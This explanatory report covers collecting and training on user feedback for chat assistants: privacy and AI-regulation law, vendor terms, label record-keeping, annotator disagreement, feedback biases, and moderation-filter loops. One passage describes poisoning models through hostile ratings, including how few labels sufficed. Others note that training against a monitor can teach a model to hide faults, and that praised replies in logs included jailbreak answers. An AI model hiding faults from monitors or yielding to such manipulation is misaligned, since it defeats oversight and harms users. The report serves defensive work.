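The EU may loosen these rules, but it has not done so yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article on legitimate interest in AI development and operation. In the Council, which represents the member states' governments, a February 2026 draft kept the article, a May draft reduced it to a recital (an explanatory passage without binding force), and a September draft restored it (European Law Blog, *A Tempting Shortcut*). The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament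 has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which is expected in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

The European Law Blog objects that the article would settle in advance part of what companies now have to prove case by case. The article might still help operators less than they hope. The 2 October draft also contained a new exception for leftover sensitive data, but a recital excluded data that people provide directly to a system in use, as chat users do.

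### What vendors may train on, and what a thumbs-up adds

The large vendors treat individuals and businesses differently. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its other services for individuals unless they opt out, and opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in.

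Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets the same default for business customers. In 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts to choose whether it could train on their chats, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years. Google's 2025 terms allowed it to use chats from the Gemini app to improve its models if the user's activity setting was on. They barred it from training on traffic from the paid version of its API, or on Workspace customers' data without permission.

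A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override these choices. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's business terms contain a similar exception, so an employee who clicks thumbs-down in a work account may allow training on a chat that the employer thought was protected. Employers should switch the buttons off where the product allows it, or at least tell staff what they share by clicking.

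This permission is surprisingly broad, since the user judged only one reply, perhaps in anger, and may have forgotten what else the conversation contains. Both vendors disclose the practice, but an operator under the GDPR would be unwise to treat a click as consent unless the button makes the consequence clear. It is safer to ask separately and collect only the rated reply and the context needed to understand it.

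Permission to keep data is also separate from permission to train on it. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, switching off training in ChatGPT does not delete any chats. All of these permissions belong to the vendor, so a company that builds an assistant on OpenAI's API needs its own notice and legal basis to train on its users' conversations.

Terms change often, so the operator should keep a dated copy of the terms in force when it collected each label. For example, OpenAI named ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of services for individuals in March 2026, but by August it named ChatGPT and Codex.

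### Training on a vendor's replies

A preference label is of little use for training without the reply it describes. If the operator rents its model, the vendor's contract governs how the operator may use that reply. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google impose similar restrictions. An operator could therefore break its contract by training its own assistant on the rated replies, even if every user has consented.

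What counts as competing is not always obvious. A general assistant for the public plainly competes with ChatGPT, while a small model that sorts a company's invoices probably does not. OpenAI's business terms have included an exception for classifiers that the customer keeps to itself, which would allow some moderation filters but not a new assistant. The operator can still use the labels to correct its prompt or compare vendors.

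### High-risk systems that keep learning

Providers of most chat assistants can change the weights without a regulator's approval. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety laws, such as toys and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including screening job applicants, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. An assistant that helps people write emails normally belongs to neither group, but it becomes high-risk if its provider sells it for ranking job applicants.

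There are exceptions for some minor tasks within Annex III, such as preparing material for an assessment that someone else makes. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* shows that these exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on an exception has to document its reasons before release.

Article 15(4), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must design these systems to remove, or at least minimise, the risk that biased outputs feed back into the data the systems later use. For example, if recruiters interview only the applicants a system recommends, their later labels contain nothing about the people it wrongly rejected. Providers must also correct any such feedback loops that remain.

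The Act does not define "continue to learn". The phrase clearly covers a system whose weights change during use, but whether it also covers one that the provider retrains offline every few months and releases as a new version is less clear. The same loop can arise in both cases, so a cautious provider would take the same precautions.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. But for systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might describe quarterly retraining on recruiters' labels, with limits on how far error rates may move. The exception would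 then cover retraining within those limits, but it wouldn't let the provider start scoring applicants' video interviews.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15. Article 43 is in Section 5, but the provider's duty to carry out the assessment is in Article 16, which is postponed, so in practice the assessment is postponed too.

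A different duty applies to ordinary assistants, which is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

### Predetermined change control plans for medical software

The United States has a more detailed version of the same idea. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The law covers devices in general, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

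A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes in enough detail for the manufacturer to test each one. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect and label data, keep test cases out of training, retrain the model, measure the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how changes might interact.

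A hypothetical program flags suspected wrist fractures on X-rays. Its plan permits retraining on images from new hospitals if two radiologists label each image and the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a held-out set. The manufacturer can release a version that finds 96% if it also meets the other criteria, but it can't lower the threshold afterwards to release one that finds 93%. Extending the program to lung tumours would change its intended use, so that needs a new submission.

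These plans apply only to software that is legally a medical device. Whether an assistant qualifies depends as much on its maker's claims as on the technology. One that its maker sells for diagnosing fractures would usually qualify, but one that explains what a fracture is usually would not.

### A record for one label

An operator can't apply these limits months later unless it stored the relevant facts with the label. Suppose a user asks the hypothetical assistant for a letter to her landlord, mentions her sister's diabetes, and gives the reply a thumbs-down. The operator runs its own model, so no vendor's contract restricts use of the reply.

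| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Thumbs-down from a signed-in adult in Ireland, 5 October 2026; reply from the operator's own model, version 7 |
| Consent | User agreed on 2 September 2026 to training on rated replies and the prompts before them; notice version 4 |
| Other people's data | Sister's name and illness; operator removed both on 6 October |
| Permitted uses | Fixing the prompt and measuring quality now; training this assistant from 4 November 2026 |
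| Prohibited uses | Training other products; sharing outside the company |
| Expiry | 5 October 2027, or earlier if the user withdraws consent or deletes the conversation |
| Used in | Nothing yet |

The training date allows for a 30-day wait. If the user withdraws consent on 20 October, the operator deletes the label from the training queue before any model is trained on it.

Now suppose she withdraws on 1 December, after the operator has trained version 8 on the label. The withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but the operator must exclude the label from further training and delete the stored copy unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. The last field now reads "version 8", so the operator knows which model to test for traces of her data.

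## Collecting labels and judging their quality

A label that the operator can legally train on can still be useless or misleading. Judging it requires knowing what the user was looking at, why this reply received a label when most do not, and whether the person who gave the label was paying attention.

### What to record with each label

The record of the thumbs-down on the letter to the landlord covered consent and permitted uses. It needs several more fields before the thumbs-down can support an update.

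| Field | Entry for this label | What the operator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 7 | Tell whether the fault comes from the current model or an older one |
| Prompt version | System prompt 12 | Tell whether the model or its instructions caused the fault |
| Question asked | "Was this reply helpful?" | Combine the label safely with labels from other tasks |
| Content rules | Edition of 1 September 2026 | Find the labels that a later rule change makes wrong |
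| Filter decision | Score 0.08, threshold 0.5, reply shown | Work out which replies could never receive a rating |
| Sampling | User volunteered the rating | Estimate how common the fault is |
| Judge | User 48213 (a pseudonym) | Count people instead of clicks, or remove one person's labels |

The prompt version is easy to neglect because changing a prompt feels like a minor edit. Suppose system prompt 12 told the assistant to keep every reply under 100 words, and users marked down hundreds of letters for being too short. The operator fixes the problem by dropping the instruction from prompt 13. If the operator later trains on the old thumbs-down ratings without knowing about the instruction, it corrects the same fault twice and the model starts writing letters that are too long.

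A rule change can make many of the moderators' labels out of date at once. In the RedNote test, four new exemptions changed the correct label on a fifth of the posts. If an operator stored the version of the rules with each label, and preferably the clause the moderator applied, it can find the affected labels and ask moderators to judge those posts again. Changing the annotators' instructions causes a similar problem. Nie and colleagues kept their instructions nearly constant for Meta's AI characters, and they say this is why batches of labels collected months apart worked well together.

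Without the sampling field, even simple counts are misleading. Suppose moderators review 500 replies drawn at random and find that 10 break the content rules, then review 500 replies that users complained about and find 200. From the random sample, the operator would estimate that about 2% of replies break the rules. If the operator stores all 1,000 labels together without recording how each reply was chosen, the estimate becomes 21%.

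The same mistake can affect a trained model. Han and colleagues trained their heart model on data in which 10% of the examples had hearts, although only about 0.1% of messages in the product receive one. A model fitted to such data overestimates how often hearts occur. The usual correction lowers a predicted 50% chance of a heart to about 0.9%, but it requires knowing both rates.

The judge's pseudonym lets the operator see whether 200 complaints came from 200 people or from one. If the operator learns that a moderator misread a rule for a month, it can find that moderator's labels and replace them. A pseudonym is still personal data, so the operator should store the labels separately from the key that links pseudonyms to accounts.

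### Choosing which replies to label

*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's report on its AI characters, describes in detail how a large product chooses what to label. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. They used users' conversations with each version as source data for the next, but paid annotators' preferences remained the main training signal throughout. Seven of the eight post-launch versions raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, although version 12 was a serious setback.

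The product generated millions of conversations, far more than annotators could read. The team first removed those that failed privacy and safety checks, then used embeddings to find and remove near-duplicate prompts. Finally, it required at least 10% of the sample to come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and capped each character at 3% of the conversations.

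These quotas stop a few popular characters from dominating training, but they also make the sample differ from real traffic. If first turns are 4% of real traffic and 10% of the sample, each first-turn label should have a weight of 0.4 when the operator estimates average quality. This calculation also depends on the sampling field.

The team also discarded pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, because these differences might distract annotators and could teach the reward model to favour longer or more cheerful text. In the remaining pairs, it tracked whether features such as a stock phrase appeared more often in chosen replies than in rejected ones. Any operator can run this check with a few lines of code. If annotators chose the longer reply in 70% of pairs, someone should read a sample to check whether the extra length was useful.

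### When annotators disagree

Even careful annotators disagree about which of two replies is more engaging. To test how much this matters, Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to independently judge the same pairs of replies from user traffic. They then trained reward models on three versions of the labels and tested each model twice, once against a single annotator's label for each pair and once on only the pairs where all three agreed. The results below are for the pointwise reward model, which scores one reply at a time.

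| Labels used for training | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, conflicts included | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One label per pair, chosen at random | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when the models were tested against single labels, but the same models had improved by about four points when tested against unanimous labels. A pairwise reward model, which reads both replies together, gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and 5.0 to 5.8 on unanimous ones. Noisy labels did no visible harm in training, since models trained on one random label per pair did about as well as those trained on unanimous pairs. The differences are probably too small to rank the three methods.

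Some arithmetic shows why errors hurt a test more than they hurt training. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the better reply, and let $q$ be the share on which the annotator picks the worse one by mistake. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the test reports this accuracy:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + a(1-2q)$$

The model is marked correct whenever it agrees with the annotator, including when both are wrong. Suppose annotators err on a quarter of the pairs and training raises the model's true accuracy from 70% to 74%. Measured accuracy rises only from 60% to 62%, half the true gain. More labels of the same quality would narrow the margin of error around the measured gain but would not correct the underestimate.

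If three such annotators judge each pair independently, all three are right on 42% of pairs and wrong on 1.6%. About 96% of the unanimous labels are therefore correct, and a four-point gain is measured as 3.7 points.

During training, wrong labels cancel part of the effect of correct ones. If 75 of 100 labels on similar pairs favour the better reply and 25 favour the worse one, the reward model settles at a score difference of 1.1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. There, each correct label pushes the difference up with a strength of 0.25 and each wrong one pushes it down with a strength of 0.75, so the two groups balance. The errors make the model less confident than clean labels would, but it still scores the better reply higher.

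Labeling mistakes cancel out only if they are unrelated to anything the model can detect. If tired annotators tend to pick the longer reply, their mistakes favor length, and the reward model learns to score longer replies higher. Collecting more labels from these annotators would strengthen that bias.

For a small team, it makes sense to collect one label per training pair and three independent judgements per held-out pair. The held-out set is expensive because, at the error rate above, all three judgements agree on only 44% of pairs. Each unanimous label therefore takes about seven judgements, and a test set of 500 pairs takes roughly 3,400. Nie and colleagues add that their experiment concerned engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that labels about factual accuracy may need stricter agreement even for training.

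Limiting a test set to pairs on which all labelers agree leaves out careless mistakes, but it also leaves out replies about which people sincerely differ. A model could get worse on all of those replies and still score well.

### Four biases in user signals

Annotators at least answer a question the operator chose, whereas users click only when they choose to. Nie and colleagues found four ways this voluntary feedback skewed the models they trained to predict user signals.

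Feedback often arrives late. For example, a user asks for help planning a holiday, and the assistant asks about the budget. The user answers without rating the question, then gives the finished itinerary a thumbs-up two turns later. A model trained on these ratings learns that long, concrete answers earn approval and clarifying questions don't, even though the question made the itinerary good.

Users also tend to rate messages as they leave. A thumbs-up on "You're welcome, have a good night" usually expresses satisfaction with the whole conversation, but the database attaches it to the farewell. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

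The share of favourable ratings also differs between uses. Suppose 90% of ratings are favourable in romantic role-play and 60% in image generation. A model can then predict ratings fairly well just by recognising the kind of request, and it will score a dull romantic reply above an excellent picture. The operator can detect this shortcut by measuring the model's accuracy separately within each use.

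The last bias comes from earlier turns. A user who has just written "Brilliant, that worked!" is likely to give the next reply a thumbs-up whatever it contains. Nie and colleagues found that their models relied too heavily on such signs of earlier satisfaction and too little on the reply itself.

Comparisons between two replies to the same prompt largely avoid the last two problems, because both replies share the same use and the same history. Single ratings don't avoid them, which is a good reason to trust thumbs-up ratings less than an equal number of comparisons, even when every user was honest.

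### People who never rate

In the invented assistant's week, users rated 950 of the 95,000 replies they saw, and 70% of the ratings were favourable. We can infer that users liked 70% of all the replies only if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating, and the ratings contain no evidence of that.

| True share of satisfactory replies | Share of satisfactory replies that users rated | Share of unsatisfactory replies that users rated |
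|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.78% | 3.0% |

All three rows produce the same 665 thumbs-up and 285 thumbs-down, apart from rounding. Collecting ratings for a year would not help the operator choose between them, because the same people would still not leave ratings.

User ratings and crowdworker judgments differed widely in a deployment of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that 31% of the users who shared their data rated at least one message, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down were almost equally common, so the ratings suggested that about half of the chatbot's messages were good. Crowdworkers who judged a sample of its messages called 83% of them good. Some of the difference may come from crowdworkers being easier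 to please than users, but much of it probably comes from users being more likely to rate a message when something goes wrong.

Users who give no feedback may also want different things from those who do. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who uses the assistant to convert units may never send one, so training on hearts would give that person's needs very little weight.

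The operator has to sample silent users to learn about them. It can ask annotators to judge randomly chosen replies, whether or not anyone rated them. It can also ask randomly chosen users for a rating and record how many it asked and how many answered. If 400 of 1,000 answer, 60% of the ratings are still missing, but that is much better than missing 99%. Asking too often annoys people, so a small random sample each week is better than a pop-up after every reply.

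Some users who never click a rating button still give feedback in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two public collections of chats. In 30 of the 34 conversations they read from WildChat, a collection of everyday use, the user's second message contained feedback. Most feedback was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare.

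Finding these remarks automatically is difficult. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to check every turn, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Using the remarks to improve another model produced gains on short questions written for a test but none on longer, more realistic ones. The remarks seem more useful for finding faults than for direct training.

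Praise in the logs needs particular care because users often praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. In the LMSYS collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. Training the model to repeat every praised reply would reward some of the worst replies.

### Careless and hostile labellers

Some labellers click at random or misunderstand the button, and others try to teach the model something false or offensive. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark to study learning from a mix of good and bad labels in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They took sentences that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were "helpers", who gave the correct label, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the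 time in the main experiment.

A classifier trained only on helpers' labels made errors on 4% of the test sentences. With the trolls' labels mixed in, the error rate rose to 31%. To find the bad labels, Ju and colleagues divided the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. Discarding every label that disagreed with the prediction lowered the error rate to 19%. The best method first discarded all labels from users who disagreed too often, then discarded the remaining suspicious labels individually, which lowered the error rate to 12%. If they had known exactly which labels were bad, the error rate would have been 8%.

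Judging users by all their labels works because one odd label could be a mistake, while eight odd labels out of ten suggest a habit. But the method failed against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe sentences and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 28% with filtering and 21% without it. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of that kind, so the model could not learn that the trolls were wrong.

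Xu and colleagues used a version of this method on real user ratings of BlenderBot 3. Removing unreliable users raised the accuracy of a reward model from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker labels instead of 94,000 user ratings raised it to 88.8%. This suggests that a small budget for paid labels can achieve more than elaborate cleaning of user ratings, although the comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers because annotators also supplied the test labels.

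Their data also give a reason not to discard everyone who behaves badly, since people can insult a chatbot and still rate it honestly. In conversations where Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, crowdworkers agreed that 81% of the replies with a thumbs-up were good, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations. When these users marked a reply as off topic, crowdworkers judged it bad about as often as they did for other users.

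A deliberate attacker is more dangerous than someone who clicks at random, because all of the attacker's labels push in the same direction. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a person with only an ordinary user's access could alter open models of about 7 billion parameters through ratings. After training on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them hostile, a model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so an operator that checked only general ability would have missed the change.

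The number of hostile labels mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 hostile labels among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary labels don't weaken the attack because they concern other subjects. If that is right, honest labels on the same subject would help, but few users may ask about that subject.

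These results probably overstate the risk in normal use. When the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, the false facts rarely appeared unless there were thousands of hostile labels. An attack that encouraged insecure code carried over to open-ended answers much better, affecting 60% of them. With DPO, the effect on multiple-choice tests was only about 11%, which looks much weaker than with KTO, although the paper calls the two comparable. Commercial models may also have protections that these lacked. Still, a determined person could leave 100 labels in an afternoon.

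### Defences and what they cost honest minorities

The simplest defence is to limit how many labels from one person can enter training. The limit should be a fixed number for the whole dataset rather than a percentage, because a hundred hostile labels remain dangerous even when they make up only 1% of a large dataset. A limit of ten a week would still let a patient attacker contribute 350 labels over the 35 weeks that the invented assistant needs to build a training set. Someone with many accounts can get around any per-account limit. Pruning near-duplicate prompts, as Meta did to save annotators' time, should also reduce the number of labels from a campaign about a single claim. The operator should count the repeats before pruning them, because forty similar complaints may come from forty people with the same problem.

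A cap on labels per person discards little useful information when thousands of people use the assistant in the same way. But if only five people write to it in Irish, a cap of ten labels each leaves at most 50 for the language, even if all five rate carefully. The operator could raise the cap for them after checking a sample of their labels.

Filtering labels by whether labellers agree can harm minorities by shrinking their share of the data, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 20% of people sincerely prefer short, blunt answers and 80% prefer gentle ones. Three people chosen at random all prefer the gentle answer 51% of the time and all prefer the blunt one 0.8% of the time. If the operator keeps only unanimous pairs, a majority of four to one becomes a majority of 64 to one.

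Trust scores have a related weakness. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) studied a setting in which only one user labels each document, so different users' labels for it can't be compared. Each user's trust score was the share of their labels that matched the classifier's. The system accepted everyone's labels at first, then ignored users whose scores were too low. This improved the classifier in simulations where some users answered at random.

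However, an honest user lowers her score every time she corrects a real mistake. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of ordinary posts but only 60% of posts in a regional dialect. A dialect speaker who labels those posts perfectly scores 60%, while a careful user who labels only ordinary posts scores 95%. One version of Lockhart and colleagues' method ignores anyone whose score isn't above average, so it would discard the dialect speaker's labels, which are the ones the classifier most needs.

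The benchmark by Ju and colleagues can't measure this drawback, because its helpers always give the one correct answer. Even so, only 54% of the examples that the best method discarded in the main experiment were troll examples. When every user was honest, filtering raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

A low trust score is a better reason to read someone's labels than to delete them. People who click at random disagree with other raters on every subject, while an honest minority usually disagrees about something in particular. Screen-reader users, for example, might mark down every reply that contains a table and otherwise rate like everyone else. A hostile campaign can also concentrate on one subject, so a person has to read the replies and decide whether the complaint makes sense.

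Waiting before training gives people time to check the labels. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a system that learns from its users in large batches and never updates the model while they are talking to it. The invented assistant already has a 30-day wait for withdrawn consent, and the operator could use that time to look for bursts of similar ratings from new accounts and set them aside before they affect a model.

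A burst of ratings may also come from honest users. If an update to a phone's screen reader makes the assistant's tables unreadable, dozens of blind users may complain on the same day, some from accounts they opened that morning. Holding their ratings out of training for a month does little harm if someone reads them right away and tells the assistant to stop using tables for those users.

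## Training on traffic that a moderation filter has screened

Users can't rate a reply that a moderation filter withheld, whereas the screen-reader users could complain about unreadable tables because they had received them. An operator's ratings therefore cover only the replies that passed the filter. If the operator trains on those ratings, the filter's decisions help shape the next model.

Training on screened traffic creates a loop. The model drafts replies, the filter withholds some, people judge the rest, and the operator trains the next model on those judgments. The filter then screens the next model's drafts. A mistake by the filter can therefore affect the training data, what the next model writes, and the data collected in the following round.

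In the example week, the filter withheld 5,000 of the assistant's 100,000 drafts. Suppose careful moderators had read every draft and found that 4,000 broke the content rules.

| | Break the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Shown | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| All drafts | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

This filter protects users fairly well, since it catches three-quarters of the violations, but its records are misleading. Only 1.05% of the shown replies break the rules, so an operator who looks only at those would underestimate the model's violation rate by a factor of nearly four. If the operator instead labels every withheld draft "bad", 40% of those labels are wrong.

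### Labels only for what the filter let through

Labels are selective when they exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using judges' bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them. Judges try to release people who will return, so the released defendants are not a random sample. A program that predicts well for them may predict badly for the defendants kept in jail.

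Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when doctors order a definitive test only for some patients, often those who already look ill, which distorts estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the two problems and cites Corbin and colleagues, who found that testing a clinical prediction model only on patients with known outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of its performance in the population it is meant for.

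Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve. If an operator wants to test a more lenient filter on last month's records, it has no user ratings for the drafts that only the new filter would release.

Missing labels are easier to recover in moderation than in bail decisions. A moderator can read a withheld draft and decide whether it breaks the rules, whereas nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Most of the missing moderation labels are absent because nobody has been paid to produce them. Only the user's reaction to the withheld draft cannot be recovered.

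### Recording the filter's decisions as labels

The easiest way to supply the missing labels is to use the filter's decision, counting every withheld draft as bad and every shown one as acceptable. Across the 100,000 drafts, this produces 3,000 wrong labels, an error rate of 3%. But the rate is 40% among the "bad" labels, where 2,000 of 5,000 are wrong, and the model learns what to avoid from these labels.

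A moderation filter tends to make the same mistake on every similar text, so its errors don't cancel out as a careless annotator's do. A model trained on the screened traffic learns to avoid whatever the filter wrongly flags. If the operator then tests that model against the filter's own records, it will appear to succeed because it has learned the same errors.

Some platforms already train on labels that no person has read. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system in which a model labels short videos, and later moderation models train on the labels it was confident about. Human annotators decide the uncertain cases. The platform also samples the accepted labels for checking at the same rate as human labels, and trains on corrections from successful appeals. Error rates still varied by language group, and in the group where the model did worst,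 it wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos. An operator who copied this system without the checks would pass these uneven errors on to every later model.

Leaving withheld drafts out of the training data avoids false labels, but it also removes three-quarters of the violations, probably including the most blatant. A model trained on the remainder has little evidence about what not to write, so it may keep drafting violations at the old rate while the filter keeps catching them. The operator will notice the violations only when the filter fails or someone loosens it. The coding tool Cursor had a version of this problem after its developers discarded the model's failed tool calls.

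An operator could instead reward the model when its drafts pass the filter, but training against a monitor can make the monitor less effective, because the model may learn to hide faults rather than correct them.

### How a topic can disappear

Suppose 3,000 of the weekly drafts answer questions about sexual health, and all are acceptable. The filter misclassifies medical terms as sexual content and withholds half. The operator records the withheld answers as bad and trains a new model, which learns to decline half of the questions that the old one answered. The operator then repeats the process.

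| Model | Questions | Answers drafted | Answers withheld | Answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Second | 3,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |
| Third | 3,000 | 750 | 375 | 375 |

After two updates, users receive a quarter of the answers they used to get, although neither the content rules nor the filter has changed.

The calculation assumes that people keep asking 3,000 questions a week, the filter lets polite refusals through, and nobody corrects the labels. It also assumes that each new model declines questions at the rate the filter last withheld answers, and that the model can't predict which answers the filter will withhold. The last assumption matters most. If the withheld answers have something recognisable in common, such as the name of a body part, the second model may learn to decline exactly those questions. It would then draft 1,500 answers,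 the filter would pass them all, and the weekly number of answers would stop falling at 1,500.

Training on the screened traffic carries the filter's mistake into the model's weights. Before the update, the operator could have restored the missing answers by correcting the filter, but afterwards the operator also has to retrain the model.

Real training would probably shrink the topic less neatly, since the model also learns from other data and a penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point. But the shrinkage would be hard to detect with the usual measurements. The share of shown replies that break the rules would hardly change, because the loop removes only acceptable answers.

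Users also respond to the filter. If a fifth of the people whose answers it withheld stop asking, the 3,000 questions fall to 2,700 the next week, and the operator may conclude that interest in the topic has waned. Other people change their wording. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) simulates a similar response among loan applicants, who adjust details such as their number of credit lines to look safer to a bank's model without becoming more likely to repay. Someone who replaces a medical term with a euphemism similarly gets past the filter without changing what they are asking, and so does someone who rewords a request for forbidden material. The people who stay are those the filter suits, and training on their ratings has its own risks, including teaching the model to flatter them.

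### Moderators who see the filter's decision

Human review can correct these errors if moderators judge each draft for themselves. But many review tools show the filter's score beside the draft, so moderators see the score before reading it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they are given, which psychologists call anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a language model's suggestions affect human labels. They asked 410 crowdworkers to label the themes in excerpts from community discussions about subjects such as vaccination. Some workers saw labels suggested by the model and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The suggestions saved no time, but workers adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. The model then scored significantly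 higher when tested against these labels, although it had not changed. A moderation filter could appear to improve in the same way, just because moderators had seen its scores.

These labels depended on interpretation, and people might rely less on a suggestion when there is a definite right answer. To study that case, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. If a moderation tool requires one click to confirm the filter's decision but a written explanation to overturn it, moderators will probably confirm too many decisions.

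Neither experiment used professional moderators. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions, but a study at Google suggests otherwise. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) gave video reviewers hints about which segments might break the rules. The first version graphed the model's scores along the video's timeline, and it raised the precision of reviewers' decisions by 10% in relative terms and recall by about 1%. The second version marked suspicious segments, and it raised precision by a further 10% and recall by a further 6%. Reviewers accepted only 35% of the marked segments, and 56% of the segments they submitted didn't overlap with any hint, so they weren't just approving what the model had found.

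The comparison treated experts' decisions as correct. The paper says the experts looked beyond the hints, which suggests that they saw them too, so some shared errors may have gone unnoticed. The team was stricter when it measured its models, using labels collected without the marked segments.

The Google reviewers had good reason to want hints, since they had limited time to search long videos for hundreds of kinds of violation. A chat reply usually takes less than a minute to read, so a moderator gains little from seeing the filter's score first. Showing the score also deprives the operator of an independent judgement.

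### When repeated retraining settles

A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A moderation filter is similarly performative, because its predictions determine which replies people see and judge.

Let $\theta_t$ stand for the model in round $t$ and $D(\theta_t)$ for the data that appear once the operator deploys it. Retraining finds the next model by minimising the average loss $\ell$ on those data:

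$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. Further retraining then changes nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If $L/\gamma$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, that factor is 0.4, and at most about 1% of the distance remains after five rounds. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, the factor is 1.2 and the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

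The theorem applies only if the loss curves upwards everywhere, and a language model's loss doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any of the conditions fails. It may still settle in practice, but the operator has to check whether it does.

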